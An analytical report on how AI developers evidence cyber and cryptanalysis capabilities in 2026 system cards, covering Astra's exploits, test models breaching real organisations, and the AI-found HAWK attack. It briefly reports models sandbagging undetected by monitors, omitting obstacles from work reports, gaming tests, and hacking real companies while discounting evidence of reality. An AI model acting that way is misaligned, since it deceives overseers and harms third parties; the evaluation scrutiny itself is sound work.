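OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains the evidence for the company's first Critical rating. OpenAI's announcement did not make clear how much its experts had helped Astra attack a browser and an operating system. According to the card, the experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but could not suggest ideas or steer the research. Astra had web access and up to 64 helper agents. Its browser exploit worked after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. They asked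 Astra to adapt the exploit to the official version, which took another 12 hours. Astra's attack on the operating system succeeded within 12 hours.

That request was a human intervention, but a minor one, because an attacker would have learned the same thing when the exploit failed on a real target. The running times understate the resources used. If all 64 helpers worked throughout, the browser attack took more than 2,600 hours of agent time. OpenAI does not say how much it cost.

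OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the public product's safeguards, according to noze. Testing with or without safeguards can change whether a score crosses a threshold. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which has 60 questions and a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%. The score rose to 90% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, as a precaution.

OpenAI gives a pass mark for each test in the biology section but none in the cyber section, although its framework calls for them. It describes the cyber results and then says it believes that Astra meets the Critical threshold. Readers cannot tell which results decided the rating, or how low the scores would have had to be for a lower one. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, separates the tests that informed the company's Critical assessment from those included only for information.

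A card can also change after release. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI expanded its account of how some alignment tests relate to the model's training. One of these was the test in which Astra never tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. Later that month, it corrected some health scores because it had misconfigured the test. The card lists its revisions in a dated change log.

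Anthropic has no cyber threshold to measure its models against, so it compares them with earlier ones. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that the two models have the strongest overall cyber abilities of any it has released, and that they match or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests. These comparisons do not show whether the models have passed a level of ability that Anthropic considers dangerous.

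Google DeepMind publishes its full results in safety reports, such as the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), and summarises them in model cards. Google also has an alert threshold below its danger threshold, which lets readers see when a model is getting close to the danger threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyber ability but not the danger threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document. Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than the OpenAI and Anthropic models above, so its lower rating is weak evidence of how the three companies compare now.

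### Missing denominators

OpenAI writes that its experts supervised "several" long attacks on real targets, and it describes two successes. It does not say how many targets Astra failed to beat, so the success rate could be two in three or two in ten. The number also matters for the rating, because one way to qualify as Critical requires exploits in "many" hardened systems.

One success proves that a model can do something at least once. To estimate how often it would succeed, a reader also needs to know the number of targets or attempts. A model that can beat only one hardened target in ten has an 88% chance of beating at least one if its testers try 20. If they then report only the success, their report looks the same as one about a far better model that succeeded at its only attempt. Even honest testers may do this, because failed runs often aren't worth writing up.

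OpenAI does give the denominator for most of its other tests. The numbers of targets below come from the Astra card, and noze lists the percentages for the public benchmarks.

| Test | What the model must do | Targets | Astra's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 41 | 100%, with five attempts at each |
| ExploitGym | Exploit known flaws in a wider range of software | 869 | 42.4% |
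| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in JavaScript engines | 183 | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how programs function without their source code | 262 | 88.0% at the first attempt, 99.2% within four |
| Sandbox Bench | Exploit software like that used in OpenAI's internal systems | 22 | 10 solved |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real products | 226 | 86 solved |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Carry out long attacks | 10 | 9 solved at least once, 59% average success |
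| Expert-supervised attacks | Find and exploit new flaws in hardened software | "Several" | 2 successes described |

The number of attempts matters as much as the number of targets. On ExploitBench, a model gets full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts takes control of the program. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would get credit for 97% of the flaws on average, and for all 41 about 27% of the time. Astra probably succeeds much more often than that, since it also scored 100% at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. But the score alone doesn't show whether a model always succeeds or often fails. Irregular avoids this problem on CyScenarioBench by reporting both the number of challenges Astra solved at least once and its average success rate.

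Knowing the number of challenges also helps readers avoid reading too much into a failure. Neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of Irregular's seven Elite challenges. But a model that solves a third of such challenges would still fail all seven about 6% of the time, so the result rules out a high success rate but not a lower one that would still be worrying.

### Running, proving and reviewing

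People can check a claimed attack by running it, by having a program verify a formal proof, or by asking experts to review the argument.

A successful run is hard to dispute, but it proves only that the attack works on the target tested. Astra's first browser exploit worked on a copy of the browser that lacked some protections. A run can also succeed for the wrong reason. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then took control using a different published flaw from memory. On ExploitGym, an AI judge has to confirm that the model used the intended flaw.

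Automatic graders can be wrong. OpenAI found that the public grading program for SEC-bench Pro could not reliably trace an attack to its cause, so the company had another AI agent audit the attempts. Outsiders also can't run an attack themselves if the developer withholds it. OpenAI has not named the browser or the operating system that Astra broke into, because many copies may still be unpatched. The makers of those products can check the claim, but everyone else has to trust them or OpenAI.

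A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a mathematical argument, so it suits theoretical attacks that nobody can run. It does not check whether the theorem means what readers think it means. For example, a formal proof that an attack takes 2^90 steps could be correct, but the figure would be misleading if each step included searching an enormous memory. Formal proof is also little help with most hacking claims, because they are about how a particular system behaves.

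Experts can judge whether a theorem is the right one, whether an attack is new and whether it matters. But they are slow and miss things, such as the error in KINDI's security proof. Experts can also read the records of a model's work, which sometimes explain a score. When OpenAI's staff did this for a biology test, they found that some versions of a model had learned from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer, which the testers had meant to keep secret. The testers have since retired the test.

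The cryptographer Matthew Green argues that checking results is now the bottleneck. In his experience, models can produce real results but are much better at producing misleading ones that look real, so their output often needs more human attention. He makes an exception for attacks that anyone can run, but this doesn't cover theoretical speed-ups such as the AES result. Green says formal proofs help, but people still have to check that the theorem is the right one. He expects the need for human checking to slow progress for some time.

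The argument seems right for theoretical cryptanalysis, where few people have the expertise to check a result and each check may take them weeks. It is weaker for ordinary hacking tests, since a program can usually confirm a stolen flag in seconds. Even there, someone has to read the records to learn how the model got the flag, and the model's own account may not help much. OpenAI found that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, as Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

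A model's failures are harder to check than its successes, because there is no attack to run and the records may not show whether the model was trying. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests, the model could do so without alerting even the monitors designed to catch this. This adds to the doubts about relying on a model's written reasoning, though it does not show that Astra underperforms without instructions. Readers therefore have to trust a developer more when it publishes a low score as evidence of safety than when it publishes a high score as a warning.

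### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators can catch errors that a developer misses or would rather not report, but they depend on the developer for access. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a detailed example, although it concerns biological risks. SecureBio, a nonprofit, received the model on 26 October. It sent OpenAI its first findings four days later and its final report on 13 November, four days before release. OpenAI supplied several versions of the model, including one with no biological safeguards.

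SecureBio tested an early version of an OpenAI model with OpenAI's separate filters switched off and found that it rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. This is a good reason to test before release, when the developer can still fix what the tests find. It also shows that an outside report may describe a version the public never used.

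AISI also had only brief access to the same model before release, and it published its Zero Energy results two weeks after OpenAI released the model. A critic with an ordinary account could not repeat the experiment in AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), because the public model's safeguards would interfere. The people best placed to check a developer's claims about ability are therefore those with special access from the developer, which they may want to keep.

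Some evidence suggests that this arrangement doesn't suppress every awkward finding. OpenAI's card includes Irregular's observation that Astra did not successfully attack a fully hardened target, which counts against the Critical rating. Irregular has also published its own assessment, so readers don't have to rely on OpenAI's summary.

A well-known evaluator named in a system card may not have checked the cyber results. In OpenAI's Astra card, the outside cyber tests are by Irregular. The card also lists sections by AISI and Apollo Research on alignment, and another by AISI on how easily people can monitor the model.

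The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes an emerging consensus among the industry group's member companies on cyber thresholds, how to evaluate them and how to manage the risk. Companies can agree on how to test without agreeing on what to publish, and neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice guarantees that the public will learn how many targets a model failed to beat.

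A useful reporting standard could require the developer to state, for every test that contributes to a risk rating, the exact model version and its safeguards, the number of targets and attempts, the budget, every human input, and the result that would have changed the rating. Most of this would fit in one row of a table, and the developer would not have to reveal how any attack works.

### When models under test entered real systems

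In 2026, several developers learned about their models' abilities by accident, when models under test entered the systems of real organisations. According to Fortune (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in the July hack of Hugging Face, but an unreleased, unnamed OpenAI model also played a key role. OpenAI learned of the hack a week later and has since deactivated the unnamed model. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* reports that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

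Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it explained that testers had told the Claude models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. Meta confirmed a similar case, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026). Google also confirmed one, and The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) that three companies had been hacked.

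These incidents are good evidence of ability because the targets, including Hugging Face, were not built as tests, whereas a cyber range may be unrealistically easy. They also show that a failed test is weak evidence of inability. GPT-5.6 Sol never took over Zero Energy, yet it had already taken part in a real intrusion. The two results are compatible because Hugging Face may have been easier to enter than AISI's hardened network, and Sol was not the only model involved in the intrusion.

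The incidents don't give a success rate, which would require knowing how often models under test had an accidental route to the outside world, how often they tried to use it, and how well defended their targets were. The number of known cases is also a minimum, because a developer that took a week to notice one intrusion may have missed others.

These incidents are weak evidence about what models do in ordinary use. The Claude models were taking hacking tests, and their testers had told them that nothing they attacked was real. A model that attacks recklessly under those conditions might behave better in ordinary work, such as tidying a spreadsheet. But the models also discounted evidence that the systems were real, which is worrying in any setting.

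The incidents made Anthropic less certain about its models' behaviour. In the card for Mythos 5.1, it raised its estimate of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved in cyber tests.

The misconfiguration also shows why readers can't fully rely on any account of test conditions. A developer can describe only the conditions it believes it created. Anthropic's testers thought their models were in a simulation, and they would have reported this in good faith before they discovered the mistake.

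## The attack on HAWK, from discovery to withdrawal

Readers have to take less on trust about the HAWK attack than about most system card results, because Anthropic published code that recovers working keys and HAWK's designers reviewed the attack before it became public. Readers still have to take Anthropic's word for how the model found the attack.

### What HAWK was for

HAWK is a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists ten submitters, among them Léo Ducas, a professor at Leiden University. HAWK's security is based on lattices, regular grids of points in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The designers started from a very orderly lattice and disguised it without changing its shape. The public key describes the disguised lattice, and the private key is the transformation that produced it. To forge signatures by recovering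 the private key, an attacker has to work out how one lattice was transformed into the other.

HAWK was attractive because it was efficient. The smaller of its two proposed versions had 555-byte signatures and a 1,024-byte public key, while the smallest signature in ML-DSA, NIST's existing lattice standard, takes 2,420 bytes. The difference may hardly matter on a web server, but some smart-card and passport readers receive only 9,600 bits a second, as another participant pointed out in a forum discussion with Mattsson (2026), *High‑level comments on additional signature schemes*. At that speed, a HAWK signature takes about half a second to arrive and an ML-DSA signature about two seconds.

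NIST was also preparing a standard from a second lattice scheme, Falcon, whose signatures are nearly as small as HAWK's. Falcon needs floating-point arithmetic, which is hard to implement safely on small devices, while HAWK needs only whole numbers. In a talk on the contest, NIST (2025) said that any new lattice signature would have to significantly outperform the two lattice schemes it had already chosen or offer substantial extra security.

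On 14 May 2026, NIST chose nine third-round candidates, of which HAWK was the only one built on lattices. According to Anthropic, nobody had deployed HAWK. NIST praised its performance but asked for further analysis of its underlying mathematical problem (Saarinen, *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, 2026). In a reply to NIST's *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026), Mattsson highlighted the agency's warning that HAWK's "relatively novel security assumptions" still needed a fuller understanding.

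### Earlier attempts

Cryptographers had been making progress toward an attack on HAWK for some time. In 2024, Hengyi Luo and colleagues broke one of the assumptions behind its original security argument, and the designers amended the assumption. Pulles, one of the designers, wrote in lecture slides that HAWK had "dodged two bullets", meaning two lines of attack that work on closely related problems but not on HAWK's.

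The most important of these attempts concerned symmetries. A symmetry of a lattice is a transformation that leaves it looking the same, as a quarter turn does to a square grid. HAWK's lattice has some obvious symmetries that don't help an attacker. In *HAWK*, van Gent and Pulles (2025) proved that anyone who knew an additional symmetry could reduce key recovery to a problem of at most half the size, which would halve the scheme's bits of security. They did not have such a symmetry, so they could not carry out the attack.

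On 25 June 2026, Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious claim in *Cryptanalysis of HAWK*. They described a method that would recover secret keys in polynomial time, so longer keys would give little protection. The method depended on four unproved assumptions, and they were careful not to say that HAWK was broken. Markku-Juhani Saarinen, a cryptographer at Tampere University, spent two days implementing it with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The method worked in 17 of 2,467 tries on a toy version of HAWK and in none of 51 tries on a version twice as large.

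The 51 failures mean little on their own, since even an unchanged success rate would have produced no successes about 70% of the time. But Saarinen also found that a quantity governing how often the method's guesses can succeed had become about 360 times worse. He concluded that one of the four assumptions was false. HAWK had withstood another attack, though by then its designers either knew of Anthropic's attack or would soon learn of it.

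### How Mythos Preview found the symmetry

Anthropic's researcher gave Claude Mythos Preview a setup similar to Claude Code, the company's programming tool, in which several agents could work together. The agents had a sandbox, mathematical software and access to published cryptography papers. After reviewing the literature extensively and running many computational experiments, they found a symmetry of the kind van Gent and Pulles had described. The work took 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

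According to Anthropic, two agents were looking into the key idea behind the attack, and the first rejected it as infeasible. The second found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed that the attack was effective.

The person running the project had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattice cryptography. Anthropic describes this person's input as mostly project management, such as advising the model how to keep track of its ideas and suggesting software libraries for checking results.

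Straznickas and Weis give a slightly fuller account in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*. They write that the human authors' part "mainly consisted of directing, organizing and verifying AI work". They also reviewed and edited the text, which AI had partly written. They call "the majority of mathematical discoveries" in the paper "AI-assisted", which is weaker than "made by AI".

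None of these accounts rules out some technical help from people. For the AES project, Anthropic published the researcher's prompts and a record of the model's reasoning at the key moment. For HAWK it published only a summary of the guidance, so outsiders cannot judge how much any such help mattered.

Even so, Saarinen's project was very different. He is a specialist who used perhaps a few hundred prompts in 48 hours and checked each small step before going on. Anthropic's operator could not have steered the mathematics in that way.

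### What the attack costs

To recover a HAWK key, an attacker has to find very short vectors in a lattice, and the work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions searched. By a common rule of thumb, one search in β dimensions takes about 2^(0.292β) steps. Halving β halves the exponent, so a symmetry that roughly halves the number of dimensions to search also roughly halves the key's effective strength in bits.

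Straznickas and Weis give these figures for HAWK's two proposed sizes and for HAWK-256, the small challenge version:

| Version | Dimensions searched | One search, by the rule of thumb | Whole attack, proven bound | Whole attack, likely cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 (challenge only) | 211 → 129 | 2^62 → 2^38 | not given | not given |
| HAWK-512 | 452 → 257 | 2^132 → 2^75 | 2^150 → 2^108 | 2^81 |
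| HAWK-1024 | 940 → 513 | 2^274 → 2^150 | 2^288 → 2^182 | 2^147 |

The whole-attack figures count logic operations and include repeated searches. The proven bound for HAWK-512 allows for nearly four million searches, probably far more than an attacker would need. The likely figure uses the same method as the HAWK designers' own estimates of 2^150 and 2^288, so it is the fairer one to compare with them. By that figure, the attack leaves both sizes with just over half their bits of security.

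Anthropic's announcement says that the expected work to break HAWK-256 fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* points out that this pair of figures doesn't appear in the paper on the attack. That paper's rule-of-thumb estimates give a factor of about 17 million, and its count of logic operations, which falls from 2^74 to 2^52 per search, gives about four million. All three factors describe the same attack, and the announcement's makes it look strongest.

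The 2^38 figure comes from a rule of thumb that leaves out a lot of overhead, so it is better for comparing attacks than for predicting how long one will take. A machine doing a billion simple steps a second would finish 2^38 of them in under five minutes. The Hacker News (2026) gives the expected running time of Anthropic's code as three hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 cores, which is about 2^50 steps at a billion steps a second per core.

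Straznickas and Weis recovered signing keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, and every attempt succeeded. The recovered keys differ from the originals, but an attacker can use them to forge signatures that the designers' own software accepts.

They did not attempt HAWK-512. A million machines each doing a billion operations a second would need about ten billion years to break it at the proven bound, or about 70 years at the likely number of operations. Neither estimate includes the time needed to move data in and out of an enormous memory. Both proposed sizes therefore remain impractical to attack, unlike the challenge version, which was broken in practice. But the attack is still a theoretical break of the real scheme, because HAWK-512 now falls far short of NIST's benchmark for the smaller size, the roughly 2^143 operations needed to find an AES-128 key by brute force.

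### From the private warning to the withdrawal

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, at least four weeks before publication, and the designers reviewed it. Straznickas and Weis say that crediting earlier work properly is harder when AI has been involved, and they especially thank the designers for helping with this. Anthropic also gave advance copies to the US government and to companies.

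The public announcement came on 28 July, on the forum that NIST runs for its post-quantum standards. The next day, The Hacker News at first reported finding no replies to the post and no independent reproduction of the attack, then added an update about the withdrawal. But according to a more detailed chronology that the security company Qtonic drew from the forum thread (Qtonic Quantum Research Team, 2026), a cryptographer had replied within about five hours that the result checked out independently. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* identifies him as Daniel Apon. The HAWK team withdrew the scheme on the morning of 29 July, about 17 hours after the first post.

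HAWK left the contest 17 hours after the public learned of a problem, but its designers had already been studying the attack for weeks. NIST's page now marks HAWK as withdrawn by its team.

### Why larger keys would not have saved it

The team confirmed that the attack roughly halves the size of the search an attacker must run, and said the straightforward repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

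As the table shows, breaking HAWK-1024 with the attack would likely take 2^147 operations, only slightly more than the 2^143 that NIST expects of the smaller size. Users would therefore have needed HAWK-1024 to get the security that HAWK-512 had promised. According to Qtonic, a participant in the forum thread had noted that a HAWK-1024 public key and signature together are about as large as those of ML-DSA-44, the smallest version of the existing standard. Users would then have had to rely on a newer, less studied assumption while saving almost no space.

 

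Another possible repair was to build HAWK on a different number system. Straznickas and Weis identify some in which their attack does not work, but they estimate that a weaker, related attack would still cut the search to about 72% of its original size. The designers would also have had to rework the scheme for the new system, and keep it efficient, in the middle of a contest.

### The attack reported from GPT-5.6

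In the same forum thread, Hengyi Luo disclosed a separate attack on HAWK and said that GPT-5.6 had produced it with minimal human guidance. Luo's draft is dated 17 July, eleven days before Anthropic's announcement, but Anthropic had discovered its attack earlier and told HAWK's designers about it in June.

The attack is public, and other specialists have compared it with their own work. The model's role is less certain. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate*, the draft was anonymous and only the forum post named Luo and GPT-5.6, so the claim of minimal guidance depends on Luo's word. Luo also knew the subject unusually well, having co-written the 2024 paper that broke one of HAWK's assumptions. This case is therefore weaker evidence than Anthropic's of what a non-specialist could do.

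Luo's result is also weaker. For HAWK-512, it requires a search in 385 dimensions, compared with 257 for Anthropic's attack and 452 in the designers' estimate. By the rule of thumb, it reduces the work of the search by about 20 bits, while Anthropic's attack reduces it by 57. The HAWK team was still checking Luo's result at the end of July.

A third attack followed on 30 July in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in HAWK*, by Mureau and Pellet-Mary, two mathematicians in Bordeaux. It seems to use a different method to reach the same 385 dimensions as Luo's attack, and part of that method also applies to a wider class of lattices than HAWK's. Mureau and Pellet-Mary found it striking that all three attacks end up searching lattices of nearly the same form, and suspect that the methods share something nobody has yet identified.

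### What the designers said

In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Ducas said that HAWK was not completely broken. People could still use it securely, but not efficiently enough for it to compete. The team had pushed the design towards maximum efficiency, knowing that this was risky. Compared with the methods NIST has standardised, he said, "We went one step too far". Three or four earlier attacks had come very close.

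Claude's contribution impressed him, but he thought it was the easier part of the work. He said the last step is often easier than finding the right direction, because "you know where you want to go". Daan van Gent, who with Pulles had supplied much of that direction, thought in retrospect that only one modest step had been missing. Saarinen also thought the HAWK team already knew most of the ingredients. Matthew Green agreed on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics, but this worried him because he expects AI to be good at patiently searching through known tools.

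The step probably looks smaller now than it did in 2025. Van Gent and HAWK co-designer Pulles had published a description of what an attacker would need, and NIST had asked for more work on the problem, but more than a year later nobody had announced finding the missing symmetry.

Ducas also supported his point by noting that a human reached similar results later the same week. If he meant Mureau and Pellet-Mary's attack, "similar" overstates the similarity, since theirs removes far fewer bits of security. The human result still shows that people were close to weakening HAWK without Anthropic's help.

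Cong Ling, one of the researchers behind the failed June attack, called the result "a historic moment in cryptology" in a forum post on 30 July that Saarinen reproduces. He wrote that AI had outpaced his group twice. One occasion was when Saarinen, with AI's help, discovered the false assumption in their June paper. The other involved a method they had presented at a conference earlier in 2026, which they thought might also shrink the problem of recovering a HAWK key.

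Ducas and his colleagues plan to keep studying the idea behind HAWK. He said that without the pressure of standardisation, they can take the time to understand it properly.

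## Disclosing weaknesses in cryptography that is in use

HAWK's designers could withdraw the scheme after Anthropic's attack because nobody had deployed it. When browsers, banks and phones already rely on a scheme, its users have to replace it, which takes years. Until they finish, anyone who knows of a usable weakness can attack them. A company that finds such a weakness has to decide whom to tell and how much to publish.

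Anthropic faced that decision twice in late 2026. On 30 November it published four papers on lattice cryptography, which underlies several of NIST's new post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI also told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet today, but have not publicly named the systems involved. The two companies say these weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers.

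### No patch to wait for

Researchers who find a coding error usually tell the software's maintainers privately, wait weeks or months for a patch, and then publish. By then, most users can be safe.

A mathematical flaw can't be patched, so waiting to disclose it until users are safe means waiting until they have moved to a different scheme. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by 2030 and post-quantum signatures by 2031, and to finish the whole migration by 2035 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Google recommends 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade*). A finder who waited for the last agency to migrate would have to keep the flaw secret for about nine years.

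The harm from publishing an attack early depends on whether anyone could run it. If the attack needs more computation than the world can supply, publishing it lets cryptographers study it without helping criminals. Anthropic could publish the lattice papers for this reason.

### What the lattice papers claim

ML-KEM is NIST's standard method for two parties to agree on a secret key. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) reports that most web servers and browsers support it, and that Signal and iMessage use it in their messaging protocols. ML-DSA, the signature standard that HAWK was designed to improve on, is less widely used so far. Both standards rely on structured lattices, whose algebraic patterns make the schemes efficient. Schemes built on unstructured lattices, which lack those patterns, are slower or bulkier but may give an attacker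 fewer weaknesses to exploit.

Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems, of the family that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use, in quasi-polynomial time. The algorithm exploits patterns in structured lattices that the best practical attacks don't use.

"Quasi-polynomial" describes how the work of an attack grows with n, the size of each structured component of the lattice. An exponential attack takes about 2^(cn) work for some constant c, so doubling n doubles the exponent, which is the number of bits of security. A quasi-polynomial attack takes about n^(c log n) work, or 2^(c (log n)²) with base-2 logarithms. Doubling n from 256 to 512 then raises the number of bits by only about 27%, because (log n)² goes from 64 to 81.

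For a large enough n, the quasi-polynomial attack always wins. But the constants determine how large that is, and they can be enormous. The figures below use invented constants, with an old attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps and a new one that takes 2^(20 (log n)²):

| n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,280 |
| 1,024 | 2^512 | 2^2,000 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,880 |
| 8,192 | 2^4,096 | 2^3,380 |
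| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^5,120 |

In this example, the new attack is a great theoretical advance but is useless against any lattice with n below several thousand. ML-KEM and ML-DSA both use n = 256. The attack gains most as n grows, but the stronger versions of both schemes keep n at 256 and use more components instead.

### What the review group concluded

On 16 November, two weeks before publication, Anthropic sent the results to several outside cryptographers. The cryptographers published their assessment as the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) on the same day as the papers. Anthropic also showed the results to the US government in advance.

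CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the attack's scale as "galactic". Breaking the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. That count would have to fall by more than 850 bits even to match AES-128, the benchmark for the smallest version of ML-KEM, whereas Anthropic's attack on HAWK-512 removed about 69 bits. Quantum operations also take far more resources than ordinary ones.

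Those 850 bits are less reassuring than they look, because better constants can remove bits very quickly. In the invented example, reducing the constant from 20 to 2 would reduce the work at n = 256 from 2^1,280 to 2^128. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, but considers it an open question whether improvements will reduce the work needed to break the real standards. Anthropic said that the results have no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

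Other findings raised confidence in lattice schemes. Anthropic said it had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. It also reported results that strengthen the theoretical case for unstructured lattices. CIRG considers these findings "meaningful evidence" that those schemes can resist quantum computers.

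The strength of the failed attacks as evidence depends on how hard Anthropic tried, as with any claim that something can't be done. CIRG has asked AI companies to share what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. If companies did this routinely, their failed attacks would help people choose a scheme.

CIRG recommends that organisations continue moving to post-quantum cryptography. Delay would leave them worse off, because a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack requires would break the systems they are replacing. CIRG also advises them to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and design their systems so that they can swap a scheme quickly. It says NIST and other bodies should prioritise standardising more diverse designs, even if these are less efficient.

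Ryan, of the security firm Trail of Bits, told people already using the lattice standards to do nothing for now, because a hurried change of keys or settings could introduce a mistake worse than the attack. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

### The weaknesses that nobody has described

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers appeared, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's cyber office said in a joint warning that AI companies had told the government about new findings that weaken some of the cryptography people use today. The NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own secrets, separately told the owners of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography.

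The agencies named no company and no algorithm, and many people assumed they meant the lattice papers. A day later Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, said they did not. He told journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned other algorithms that are in use now. He would not say which algorithms or whether the threat involved quantum computers, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

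Anthropic and OpenAI gave more details in their joint statement of 5 December. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so they have existed for as long as the schemes have. They do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. The companies said they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government about what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

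People outside the two companies and the NSA also know. Whitehouse's agency heard from the NSA through classified channels. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and could not give all the details. Cloudflare was one of eight large technology companies, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, that publicly backed the agencies' advice on 2 December. It is unclear how many of the eight were briefed.

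VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, gives a longer history without naming his sources. He writes that the companies and the government had discussed the subject privately since the summer, with Google less involved. By his account, the companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The joint statement is more definite that weaknesses exist, but it does not indicate what resources would be needed to exploit them.

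### What a reader can check

The three disclosures leave an outsider in very different positions:

| | HAWK attack | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected schemes | Named | Named | Not named |
| Method | Published, with code | Published | Withheld |
| Can outsiders run it? | Yes, on the small challenge version | No | No |
| Cost of an attack | Published estimates | Far above 2^1000 quantum operations for the smallest standard versions | Not given |
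| Outside review | HAWK's designers and other cryptographers | CIRG, Ryan and NIST | Officials vouch for it, without details |

A reader with the right training can work through the lattice papers and find a mistake, as Saarinen did with the June attack on HAWK. Other readers can see whether cryptographers who have read the papers agree. Readers cannot check the undisclosed weaknesses, whatever their training, because the details have not been published.

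The discovery is probably real, since it would be strange for two competing companies and the agencies of two governments to endorse one that did not exist. But their statements are not four independent checks, because the NSA learned of the discovery from the companies and the British agency learned of it from the NSA. Whitehouse may have called it valid because his own mathematicians had checked it, or because he trusted the Americans.

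Both companies are also bringing forward the migration of their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027, with critical systems finishing sooner. That is expensive and disruptive, so they probably take the weaknesses seriously. But the plans don't show how serious the weaknesses are, because the companies also had to worry about quantum computers and about looking careless after supporting the government's call.

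The three US bodies said that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Read strictly, that wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow. Anthropic and OpenAI later went further and said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public. That description would still fit both an attack that reduces a 128-bit scheme to 110 bits and one that a government with a very large budget could run in two years' time.

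NIST's statement of 3 December did little to narrow the range. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) points out that the confidence NIST expressed appears to concern only the published lattice work. NIST also said that it and other cryptographers should re-evaluate how long the older standards will remain adequate, and that it would soon issue a faster timetable for retiring them, but it did not tell users what had changed.

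Readers also can't tell how much of the work the models did. The companies say that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which could describe a model working alone for a week or a specialist using one as an assistant. For HAWK, Anthropic at least published a summary of the human guidance.

### The reported request for a pause

VandeHei reported on 6 December that the Trump administration had asked the companies to pause their work on code-breaking, and that it was unclear whether all of them had done so. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the research and use it.

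A day later, Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering sweeping restrictions on such research. Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026) says these could include security clearances for researchers and a right for the government to see findings first. It also cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused work. According to Soghoian, the same report said that the NSA had already shut the research down.

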